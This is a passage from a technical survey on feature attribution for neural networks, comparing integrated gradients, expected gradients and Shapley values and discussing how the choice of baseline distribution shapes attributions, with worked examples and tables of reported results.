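Let $f = x_1^2 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Both features equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the slopes are $2\alpha^2$ for the first feature and $\alpha^2$ for the second, which integrate to 2/3 and 1/3. In baseline Shapley, adding the first feature in either order leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2.

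The model multiplies three factors, $x_1 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$, and integrated gradients credits each factor equally, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the credit. Baseline Shapley uses only the model's values at the corners of the box, where $x_1^2 x_2$ equals $x_1 x_2$, so the second factor of $x_1$ doesn't affect the result. Cutting each feature into ten steps adds intermediate points to the Shapley calculation and moves its split to $(0.65, 0.35)$.

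We now add a second baseline, $(1, 0)$, with equal weight. For this baseline, the first feature already has its baseline value, so both methods attribute the entire change in output to the second. Averaging over the two baselines gives $(1/3, 2/3)$ for expected gradients and $(1/4, 3/4)$ for random-baseline Shapley.

| Baselines | Expected gradients | Random-baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ only | $(2/3, 1/3)$ | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |
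| $(1, 0)$ only | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Both, equal weight | $(1/3, 2/3)$ | $(1/4, 3/4)$ |
| Independent standard normal | $(1/3, 2/3)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

The gap is smaller with two baselines than with $(0, 0)$ alone, but only because the methods happen to agree on the one that was added. Infinitely many baselines, in the last row, give the largest gap of all. Feng and colleagues derive closed formulas for both methods on the mirror-image model $x_1 x_2^2$. Subtracting one from the other and swapping the features back shows that, for each baseline, Shapley gives the second feature

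$$\tfrac16\,(x_2 - x'_2)(x_1 - x'_1)^2$$

more than integrated gradients does. The gap between the averaged methods is the mean of this expression over $D$. Positive and negative terms can cancel for a particular input, and with the normal baselines they do so whenever $x_2 = 0$. Drawing more samples from the same $D$ only estimates the mean more precisely.

Having many features does not make the methods agree either. A model that sums a thousand copies of $x_1^2 x_2$, each with its own pair of features, has 2,000 inputs, and the methods disagree on every pair by the same amount as before.

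Whether the disagreement is an error depends on which properties the user wants attributions to have. With a single baseline, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both satisfy the four standard properties of the Shapley value (completeness, zero for ignored features, linearity and symmetry). Sundararajan and Najmi show that, if attributions must also be independent of the features' units, adding demand monotonicity leaves only baseline Shapley, while adding proportionality leaves only integrated gradients. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Proportionality means that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values, as in the split of 180 to 36 for the input $(5, 1)$.

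Each method can seem odd compared with the other. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zeros, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its integrated gradients attribution from 0.9 to 0 but raises its baseline Shapley value from 0.45 to 0.5. However, baseline Shapley has to run the model on hybrids that mix features of the input and the baseline. For images with a black baseline, these hybrids are patchworks of black pixels and picture. Integrated gradients instead uses darker versions of the same picture, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less unrealistic.

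### The claims in the software documentation

According to the SHAP documentation, integrated gradients values are "a bit different from SHAP values", and expected gradients samples its references from a background dataset to bring the two closer. Sampling gives expected gradients the same baselines and the same total as random-baseline Shapley. The remaining difference is in how the methods divide the total among features within each comparison with a baseline, which sampling does not change. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also groups expected gradients with the Shapley-based methods developed as fast approximations. It would be more exact to describe expected gradients as an average of Aumann-Shapley values.

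The Captum documentation gives two conditions for the approximation: the input features are independent, and the "explanation model" is linear. The last row of the table tests the first condition with independent baseline features, and expected gradients still gives the first feature 1/3 while random-baseline Shapley gives it 0.

Some versions of SHAP fill in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that these versions coincide with random-baseline Shapley when the features are independent. Independence therefore matters for whether the two kinds of Shapley value agree, but not for whether expected gradients equals random-baseline Shapley.

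Shuffling each column of the background data separately is not a safe way to make the features independent, because it can change the attributions. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $x_1 x_2$ and the baselines are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ with equal probability, so the mean output is 0.5. After shuffling, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely and the mean output is 0.25. For the input $(1, 1)$, each feature's attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

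Captum's second condition is that the explanation model is linear, meaning that it adds up the effects of the features. Any list of attributions with the right total meets this condition, including both answers in every row of the table. The condition therefore doesn't restrict the network and cannot make the two methods agree.

A stronger version does restrict the network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which uses Captum's name for the method, lists "approximately linear behaviour between the baseline and the input" among its assumptions. If this means linear along the straight path, it is still too weak. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output along the path is simply $\alpha$, a perfect straight line. Integrated gradients gives the first feature everything,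 but baseline Shapley gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because neither feature raises the minimum on its own. (For a similar case, the input $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own formula gives 1/2 each.)

Linearity over the whole box, including the hybrids, is sufficient. Both methods then give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the slope in feature $i$. The slopes may differ from one baseline to the next, and the features may be correlated. If the model is only approximately linear over the box, with slopes close to constant, the attributions are approximately equal. This is a demanding condition for an image classifier when the baseline is an unrelated photograph. Feng and colleagues point out that $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the counterpart of the $\min$ example, arises naturally in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive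 inputs through unchanged.

### Choosing baselines to imitate the Shapley value

Specially constructed baselines might close the gap between expected gradients and the Shapley value when ordinary ones don't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose one such method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*. It samples coalitions of different sizes. For each coalition, it builds a hybrid baseline that uses the input's values for the features in the coalition and default values, such as zero, for the rest. It then runs integrated gradients from every hybrid to the input and averages the results. This is expected gradients with a baseline distribution that depends on the input.

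The reasoning is that integrated gradients from a hybrid can approximate the effect of adding each missing feature to that coalition. One run covers all the missing features, but the approximation is inexact because the run adds them together, whereas the Shapley formula adds them separately. Liu and colleagues name this as one source of discrepancy, and the use of only a sample of coalitions as another.

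For $x_1^2 x_2$ with the input $(1, 1)$ and default values of zero, the second source disappears because there are few enough coalitions to include them all. The baseline $(0, 0)$ has weight 1/2, and $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have weight 1/4 each. Integrated gradients from these baselines gives $(2/3, 1/3)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, respectively. Their weighted average is $(7/12, 5/12)$, halfway between the integrated gradients result for the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the Shapley value of $(1/2, 1/2)$.

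The method can also give the wrong attributions on a linear model, where plain integrated gradients is exact. For $x_1 + x_2$ with the same input and defaults, it gives $(3/4, 3/4)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, because a feature gets no credit from a hybrid that already contains it. Liu and colleagues aim to recover only the relative sizes of the contributions, which are correct here. A user who needs attributions in units of the output that sum to its change from the default input cannot use the method without modifying it.

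Liu and colleagues' main test uses GridWorld, a toy environment in which an agent moves across a small grid towards a goal. The players are individual moves, 12 of them on a 2×2 grid and 20 on a 2×3 grid, and a coalition's value is the best reward its moves can earn. They trained a small network to reproduce these rewards and compared each method's ranking of the moves with the true Shapley ranking, averaging over ten runs. On both grids and with two reward functions, their method had a higher rank correlation than integrated gradients with a random, an all-zero or a mean baseline, and its results varied less between runs.

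They also removed the highest-ranked pixels from 500 ImageNet photographs and measured how often a ResNet classifier kept its original prediction. Their method scored close to the zero and mean baselines. The evidence therefore supports a better Shapley ranking on small games but shows no clear gain on photographs. They did not compare their method with expected gradients using ordinary data as baselines, so whether coalition baselines beat a plain background sample remains open.

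### Measured gaps on trained networks

The examples above prove that a gap can exist, but not how large it is on real networks. There seems to be no published measurement of expected gradients against exact random-baseline Shapley values. The nearest evidence concerns integrated gradients with a single baseline.

Ancona and colleagues trained a network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features: age, sex and 16 voice measurements. With so few features, they could compute exact Shapley values for 100 test cases, which took $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ network evaluations per case. For two larger networks, they estimated the Shapley values by sampling feature orders until the estimates converged. One network detected short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the other classified images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. The estimates for 50 digit images took about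 6 million evaluations and four hours.

They scored each attribution method by its average error and its rank correlation with the Shapley values, using a baseline of zeros throughout. On all three networks, integrated gradients was further from the Shapley values than their own method, which passes the mean and variance of random coalitions through the network layer by layer. On the DNA task, a combination of DeepLIFT rules also did better than integrated gradients. They conclude that gradient-based methods approximate Shapley values quickly but coarsely. They were proposing a competing method, and they report the results in charts without printed values. Still, they computed the Shapley values exactly for the 18-feature network, so the error there cannot come from sampling.

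Feng and colleagues reach a milder conclusion from simulated data. They generated 10,000 examples from a sum of five one-feature functions, including $x_2^3$ and $\exp(-2x_3)$, and fitted a ReLU network to them. The two methods agree exactly on the true function. They differed slightly on the fitted network at 100 test inputs, because a network fitted to noisy data from an additive function is only approximately additive. A second simulation had eight features and several interactions, including $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5, x_6)$. The methods disagree on this true function, and fitting a network did not make the differences substantially larger.

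They judge the differences "not excessively big" and choose between the methods based on convenience. They prefer baseline Shapley because it also works for tree-based models, which have no useful gradient. The approximation is unnecessary for those models because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in polynomial time.

Measurements are scarce because the number of evaluations needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature. *Verified SHAP* (2026) says that researchers therefore test their estimators on toy-sized networks or on other models whose exact values can be computed, and that the results may not carry over to real networks. It offers an algorithm that uses neural network verification to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values, then tightens the bounds until they meet.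 The paper presents this as a first step towards larger problems.

For a small tabular model, a user can compute exact random-baseline Shapley values and measure how much expected gradients differs from them. With 10 features and 100 baselines, the exact values take at most 102,400 forward passes per input, which is modest for a small network. With 18 features they take about 26 million, so sampling feature orders is more practical.

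## What different baseline distributions say about an absent feature

The baseline distribution $D$ determines the mean output $\mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, and therefore the total that the attributions must add up to. It also determines which values the model receives in place of absent features, and whether those values are consistent with each other.

A model with two pixels shows how much the attributions depend on this choice. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The pixels are neighbours and always match in the training images. Both are bright in 80% of the images and dark in the rest. For a single baseline $x'$, integrated gradients gives the first pixel $(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 + x'_2)/2$. The table shows the average of this expression over several kinds of baseline, for an image with two bright pixels and one with two dark pixels. The second pixel always gets the same attribution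 as the first.

| Baselines | An absent pixel is | Mean output | Each pixel, both bright | Each pixel, both dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Dark | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | Equally likely to have any brightness | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Near its actual value | Same as the input's | 0 | 0 |
| Training images | As in a random training image | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
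| Training images, each pixel shuffled separately | As in a random training image, chosen anew for each pixel | 0.64 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Training images with a similar output | As in another image that scores alike | Same as the input's | 0 | 0 |

The dark pixels get zero attribution with the black baseline. When training images are the baselines, each dark pixel gets −0.4, because the pixels' darkness lowers the score from its usual 0.8 to 0.

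### Noise

Uniform noise needs only a range of valid values, not data. It treats every value in that range as equally likely and every feature as independent of the others. The range is obvious for pixels but may not be for tabular data. If incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 10 million, uniform noise has a mean of 5 million, and how far their income falls below that mean will dominate the explanation for almost any applicant.

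With Gaussian noise around the input as the baseline distribution, an absent feature is one whose value is known only imprecisely. As shown earlier, every feature of a linear model then gets zero attribution, and so do both features of the product $x_1 x_2$, as the table shows. This distribution is a poor choice for explaining why a score is high, because the baselines score about the same as the input.

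A different kind of Gaussian noise takes its mean and variance from the training data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses such noise as one of two baselines for a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. The noise keeps the general statistics of the recordings but destroys their patterns over time, so the absent signal has a plausible voltage at any moment, but one unrelated to the voltage a moment before. If the noise matches the mean of each feature separately, it gives a linear model the same attributions as baselines drawn from the training data, because a linear model's attributions depend only on the baseline means. The attributions can differ when the model responds to combinations of features.

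### Training data, whole or shuffled

Erion and colleagues represent not knowing a feature's value by integrating over a dataset. Sturmfels and colleagues give the rationale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Supervised learning already assumes that the training data and new cases come from the same distribution, so the training examples are samples from that distribution and there is no need to invent a noise model.

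A baseline drawn as a whole record from the dataset keeps the relations between its features. A baseline patient aged 8, for example, has the height and weight of a child. Shuffling each column separately keeps each feature's distribution but breaks these relations, so it may produce an 8-year-old who weighs 100 kilograms.

For a model that adds up one-feature functions, shuffling changes nothing, because the attributions depend only on each feature's own distribution. For $x_1 x_2$, it raises each attribution by half the covariance of the two features. In the table the covariance is 0.16, which accounts for the step from 0.1 to 0.18. Shuffling is reasonable when privacy rules leave the user with a histogram of each feature and no whole records. Otherwise it discards information about the data for no clear gain. (The shuffled DNA sequences that Shrikumar and colleagues used are something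 else, since they rearrange the letters of the input itself.)

### Whether training data removes the blind spot

The main argument for averaging over the training data is that a feature no longer gets zero attribution just for matching the baseline. This is largely true of exact matches, because a match now guarantees zero only if all the baselines share the input's value, as they might for a border pixel that is black in every scan.

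Expected gradients works well in the blood sugar example, where a dangerous reading of 0 adds 0.6 to the risk score and an all-zero baseline attributed none of that increase to blood sugar. If one baseline patient in a thousand has a reading of 0, a patient with that reading now gets a blood sugar attribution of 0.5994, and a patient with a normal reading gets −0.0006.

In a linear model, a feature at its baseline mean still gets zero attribution, whatever its weight. In nonlinear models, the zero can fall at other values. For Hentschel's model $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ with standard normal baselines, the first term averages 2, so the first feature gets zero at about −0.41 and 2.41, where that term also equals 2. At its mean of 0, the feature gets −1. In additive models generally, expected gradients gives a feature zero at any value whose effect on the output is average, whereas a single baseline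 gives it zero at the baseline's value.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is correct. If the question is why an output deviates from the mean output, a feature at its mean has contributed nothing. On the same grounds, they defend the unequal attributions that a symmetric model can produce, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider a failure of symmetry.

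The zero attribution misleads someone who wants to know what the model relies on. If a lending model subtracts one point for every year of an applicant's age, and the mean age in the baseline data is 45, then age gets an attribution of zero for a 45-year-old applicant. An auditor who looked only at this case would conclude that age played no part, yet the same model would give a 65-year-old an attribution of −20 for age. Attributions for many applicants, or the model's slope with respect to age, would show that the model uses age.

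The mean of the baseline distribution is also not always a typical value. If a sensor reads close to 0 half the time and close to 100 the other half, a reading of 50 is very unusual, yet its attribution in a linear model is zero. A baseline distribution with a different mean gives zero attribution to a different value, which is one reason to choose the distribution to suit the question.

### Baselines that the model scores alike

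Yang and colleagues think the whole training set is too broad a source of baselines. Their method, Local Path Integration (LPI), draws baselines from what they call the input's local distribution. Its theory starts from weak dependence, a property that Srinivas and Fleuret proposed in 2019. Many networks are piecewise linear, and weak dependence requires an attribution to depend on the input only through the linear piece that contains it.

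Yang and colleagues use the example of a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ for the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ for $(4, 4)$. They call this misleading because both inputs lie in the piece where the first feature has three times the slope of the second. They propose taking baselines from that piece.

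This does not deliver the intended property. Within one piece, integrated gradients multiplies each feature's slope by its difference from the baseline. For the input $(4, 4)$, the baseline $(2, 3.5)$ gives $(6, 0.5)$ and the baseline $(3.5, 2)$ gives $(1.5, 2)$. Neither matches the 3 to 1 ratio of the slopes. The proof gets around this by leaving out the difference term. Staying within a piece also brings back saturation, because if the output is flat around the input, every baseline on the flat part gives zero attribution.

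The procedure itself is looser than the theory:

1. Run every training image through the network and collect its raw class scores.
2. Group these score vectors into a few clusters with the k-means algorithm. Yang and colleagues use 9 clusters for the VGG-16 network and 7 for ResNet-34.
3. Split each cluster into smaller ones, keep the image nearest to each centre, and weight it by the share of the cluster's images that it stands for.
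4. For a new input, find the cluster that its scores fall into, draw baselines from that cluster's representatives, and take one gradient at a random path position for each.

"Local" therefore means that the network gives similar outputs, and two local images may have very different pixels. The clusters are also broad. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with 7 or 9 clusters, each covers more than a hundred classes on average. The printed sampling formula also counts the local density twice, because it draws baselines from the local distribution and then multiplies by its density.

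Yang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. LPI and expected gradients each used 20 baselines with one random step per baseline, and integrated gradients used 20 steps. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
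| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | **0.175** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| LPI | **0.487** | **0.547** | **0.175** | 0.257 |

LPI beats expected gradients in all four columns, clearly on insertion (by 0.044 and 0.021) and barely on deletion (by 0.005 and 0.002). The LPI paper also reports that LPI with 5 samples did better on ResNet-34 than expected gradients with 20. Its claim that LPI consistently outperforms all the related methods doesn't hold in the last column, where the plain gradient does better (0.175 against LPI's 0.257). Integrated gradients does worse than a random ranking in the same column, which is a reason to be careful with all the results there.

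They also claim that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background, but their evidence is a handful of example maps. They did not measure how much attribution falls on the background or show that the network ignores it. With only 20 draws per image, some of the background attribution could be sampling error.

The maps could plausibly differ even if neither method is in error. The sea around a killer whale helps distinguish the photograph from random training images, so a network may well use it as evidence for "killer whale", and expected gradients would then attribute part of the output to it. If many of LPI's local baselines, which score similarly to the photograph, also show animals in water, LPI would attribute little to the sea. The two-pixel table shows the extreme case, where every baseline with the same output has the same pixels, so there is no difference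 to attribute. LPI's totals are also measured from a different mean output for each cluster, so attributions for inputs from different clusters are not directly comparable.

### Whether present features should inform absent ones

Suppose a patient's record says that she is pregnant, and her sex is the absent feature. Drawing sex at random from the training data makes the patient male about half the time, which drawing it only from pregnant patients avoids. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which is the right way to remove a feature when computing Shapley values.

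Janzing and colleagues defend unconditional draws. In their example, the model is $f = x_1$, and the data contain two binary features that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input $(1, 1)$, unconditional draws give attributions of $(0.5, 0)$. With conditional draws, fixing $x_2 = 1$ also fixes $x_1 = 1$, so the second feature alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The attributions become $(0.25, 0.25)$, which gives half of the credit to a feature the model does not use.

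The argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the quantities they represent in the world. Measuring the effect of one input means setting it to a value and leaving the others as they would have been, so setting it should not change the distribution of the others. The others keep their relations to one another, as they do in whole training records but not in shuffled ones.

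Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, define the value of a set of features as the mean output given that those features have their observed values. Among estimates of the output that use only those features, this mean has the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming the features are independent can lead to very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

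Both groups report experiments in which their own approach is more accurate, but each uses a standard that favours it. Janzing and colleagues measure error against $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which for a linear model is exactly the unconditional attribution, while Aas and colleagues measure it against the conditional Shapley values. The experiments therefore show how well each quantity can be estimated, but not which quantity is preferable.

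*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a less circular argument for conditioning. Unconditional draws combine parts of different records, so the model has to score inputs off the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. These inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, and its behaviour on them may be arbitrary.

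To show the consequences, they generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector that classified every record correctly, and counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. With unconditional draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional draws produced far fewer errors. Unconditional draws did worse because splicing a record of zeros with a record of ones creates new outliers, so the detector flags inputs that are supposed to represent normality. The correct explanation is known from how the data were generated, which makes the test harder to dismiss, although it again takes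 the data as the standard.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to stop depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its unconditional attribution for sex was zero, while the conditional attributions were similar for both models. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides possible bias, since the model can reconstruct sex from other features and be as biased as before. Janzing and colleagues would consider the zero correct, because this model does not use the input for sex. The two sides disagree mainly about whether "depends on sex" refers to an input of the program or to the information that the input carries.

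Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the answer depends on the application. Their first case is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to their means in that order, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the unconditional ranking. They acknowledge that this is nearly guaranteed for a logistic regression, because a feature's unconditional attribution is the change in log-odds from setting it to its mean. But that change is also what an applicant would want to know about this model.

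In Chen and colleagues' second case, the model is only a means of learning about biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response caused by 40 of them. When they fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the unconditional ranking. They got a similar benefit from unconditional attributions by fitting an elastic net instead, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For a user of expected gradients who wants to learn about the data, this suggests changing the model before changing the attribution method, though the test covered only linear models.

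Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that conditional attributions are more robust to changes in the model, while unconditional attributions are more robust to changes in the input. If two models give nearly equal outputs on all realistic inputs, their conditional attributions must be close. Their unconditional attributions are guaranteed to be close only if the outputs are nearly equal on all inputs, so a developer can manipulate these attributions by changing the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. Small changes to the input can move conditional attributions more because those changes also alter the distribution of the absent features. Conditional distributions are also harder to estimate, and errors in the estimate carry over to the attributions.

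### The side that expected gradients takes

Expected gradients takes the unconditional approach because it draws baselines without regard to the input's values. In Janzing and colleagues' example, it gives attributions of $(0.5, 0)$. The second attribution is zero for any choice of $D$ because the model doesn't use that feature. LPI also gives an unused feature zero attribution, even though its baselines depend on the input.

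Expected gradients has no obvious conditional version. A Shapley calculation conditions on a definite set of present features at each step. Along the straight path from baseline to input, all features are partly present at once, so there is no such set to condition on.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the path instead. Its method, causal expected gradients, requires a graph of which features cause which, and a second model that predicts each feature from its causes. It then passes credit from a feature back to its causes. If the second feature in Janzing and colleagues' example causes the first and fully determines it, the attributions become $(0, 0.5)$, the reverse of the ordinary result. The method deliberately gives up the guarantee that features the model ignores receive zero attribution. Biologists, for example, may want to credit the protein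 that regulates a gene even if the model uses only the gene's activity. The method also needs several points on each path, while ordinary expected gradients can use just one.

Michiels and colleagues write that integrated and expected gradients implicitly assume independent features. This is true if the goal is to recover conditional or causal effects. But expected gradients with whole training records as baselines does not need that assumption to measure how the model's inputs affect its output.

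### Unrealistic points between real inputs

Using real photographs as baselines makes both ends of every path realistic, but not the points between them. Halfway along, the network receives an equal blend of two unrelated pictures. Sturmfels and colleagues note that interpolated images fall outside the training distribution unless one makes a strange assumption of convexity, meaning that any blend of two realistic images is realistic. Blends also have too little contrast. If the input and the baseline are independent draws from the same distribution, the standard deviation of each pixel at the midpoint is 71% of its normal value.

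Tabular data have the same problem. In Frye and colleagues' simulated records, a path from a record of zeros to a record of ones passes through points where every reading is about 0.5, and no record in the data looks like that. Training doesn't directly constrain the gradients at such points. Completeness still fixes the total for each path, but these gradients affect how that total is divided among the features.

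Baselines close to the input avoid most of this, but they leave little difference in output to explain. LPI does not avoid it, because blending two photographs produces a double exposure even when their scores are similar.

Even a path that stays entirely among realistic inputs would not make the division unique. In the data where two features are always equal, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same output for every real case and at every point on every path between real cases. Yet for the input $(1, 1)$, expected gradients attributes $(0.5, 0)$ to the first model and $(0, 0.5)$ to the second. The attributions differ because a partial derivative measures what happens when one feature changes and the other stays fixed, and the data contain no such case.

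## Choosing a reference population to fit the question

An attribution explains why the model gave one output rather than another. With expected gradients, the other output is the model's mean output over the baselines, so a user who knows which comparison they want can choose baselines to match.

Hentschel gives the example of a rejected credit application. If the applicant wants to know why the bank rejected the application rather than accepting it, the natural baselines are the applications it accepted. Suppose a credit score is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, minus 10 points for each missed payment, and the bank accepts scores of 35 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and two missed payments scores 20. The model is linear, so the baselines affect the attributions only through their means.

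| Baselines | Mean income | Mean missed payments | Mean score | Attribution of income | Attribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | 1.5 | 30 | −5 | −5 |
| Accepted applicants | 50 | 0.2 | 48 | −10 | −18 |
| Rejected applicants | 40 | 2.8 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

A rejected applicant's income and missed payments lower the score equally when the baselines are drawn from all applicants. The missed payments matter most when the baselines are accepted applicants, but they count in the applicant's favour when the baselines are other rejected applicants, most of whom missed more payments.

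The accepted applicants are still a poor guide to what this applicant would have to change. Their average score is 28 points higher than this applicant's, but 15 more points would be enough to be accepted. To explain the distance from the cut-off, the baselines should score close to 35. Hentschel's companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), allows for this choice and describes two earlier ways to get such baselines. One constructs a single artificial input on the decision boundary, and the other generates a set of altered cases near it. Hentschel prefers real cases, because an artificial point may lie far from any data and a generator needs an accurate model of how all the features vary together.

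Restricting the population can also remove features from the explanation. Another of Hentschel's examples compares a newborn girl's predicted adult height with the benchmark for girls. Every baseline has the same sex as the input, so sex gets an attribution of zero. That suits a parent, but an auditor who compared rejected women only with other women would also see an attribution of zero for sex, even if the model subtracted points for being a woman.

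### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Hentschel singles out one question as canonical: why does the model predict this value rather than the value it would predict with no information about the case? This second value is the neutral prediction, $f_0$. For regression it is the mean outcome, and for classification it is the set of class frequencies. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) averages integrated gradients over realistic inputs that receive the neutral prediction:

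$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \,\big|\, f(x') = f_0\big] .$$

With continuous data, hardly any case has a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so the method gives more weight to training cases that come closer. For a model with one output, it works as follows:

1. For each training case $j$, compute the gap $r_j = f(x_j) - f_0$.
2. Give the case a weight $q_j$ proportional to $\exp(-r_j^2/2\tau^2)$. Hentschel suggests setting the width $\tau$ to a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth.
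3. Adjust the weights so that the weighted mean prediction is exactly $f_0$.
4. Run integrated gradients from the weighted cases and take the weighted average.

The adjustment in step 3 is

$$w_j = q_j\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_j - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the gaps under the weights $q_j$. Suppose 30% of the weight is on cases one unit below the neutral prediction, 50% on cases exactly at it, and 20% on cases one unit above. The mean gap is −0.1. The formula changes the three shares to 24.5%, 51% and 24.5%, which brings the mean gap to zero.

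If the formula makes some weights negative, setting them to zero would upset the balance, so Hentschel solves a constrained optimisation problem instead. This problem has no solution if every prediction is on the same side of $f_0$, which Hentschel takes as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed. The paper's appendix also describes ways to estimate the weighted average by sampling, which takes less computation.

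Local Path Integration also selects baselines by the model's output, but its baselines are cases whose output is close to that of the input being explained. CIG uses the same baselines for every input, all with outputs close to the average, so its attributions for different inputs share a reference value and can be compared.

### What changes in the running example

For the model $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ with standard normal features, the neutral prediction is 2, so neutral inputs lie on the curve $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$. At the most common value of $x_1$, which is 0, the first term is 1, so $x_2$ must also be 1. Neutral inputs therefore tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the population. In Hentschel's simulation, neutral inputs have an average $x_2$ of about 0.44 and an average $(x_1 - 1)^2$ of about 1.56, compared with 0 and 2 in the whole population.

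At the input $(3, 1)$, CIG gives about $(4 - 1.56,\ 1 - 0.44) = (2.44, 0.56)$, while expected gradients gives $(2, 1)$. Both sum to 3. When the model's mean output equals the neutral prediction, as it does here, the two methods attribute the same total but may divide it differently among the features.

Hentschel describes this difference as a bias in expected gradients, but it is a bias only if the user wants the CIG value. At the input $(0, 0)$, both features equal their population means. Expected gradients gives $(-1, 0)$, and CIG gives about $(-0.56, -0.44)$. CIG gives the second feature a negative attribution, even though its value is average, because cases that score 2 usually have a higher value of it. CIG suits a user who wants to know how this case differs from cases with an average score. Expected gradients is better for finding out which of the case's values push its score away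 from the average for the whole population.

A neutral prediction also doesn't mean the inputs are uninformative. An applicant with a very high income and many missed payments can get an exactly average score because strong evidence in each direction cancels out. Selecting cases by their prediction can also make features related when they are not related in the full data. In the running example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent in the population, but among neutral cases $x_1$ fully determines $x_2$.

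CIG has the practical advantage of drawing no baselines at random, so repeated runs on the same data and model can give identical results, though these can still be imprecise. In the companion paper, Hentschel explains the same model with 101 near-neutral observations instead of a very large sample. The paper uses Shapley values, which are identical for this model. The averages it reports imply attributions of about $(2.56, 0.44)$ at the input $(3, 1)$. The first feature's attribution differs by 0.12 from its large-sample value because of which observations happened to be in the data.

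### Results on digits and house prices

Hentschel compared the methods on two real datasets. The first contains 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, which a neural network classifies with 98.1% accuracy. The second contains 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, for which a network predicts the logarithm of the price. A feature's aggregate importance here is its mean absolute attribution over the test cases. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists of attributions are to being proportional, and is 1 when they are exactly proportional.

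| CIG compared with expected gradients | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of aggregate importance | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Median cosine similarity for single predictions | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Predictions with the same top feature | 55% | About 80% |

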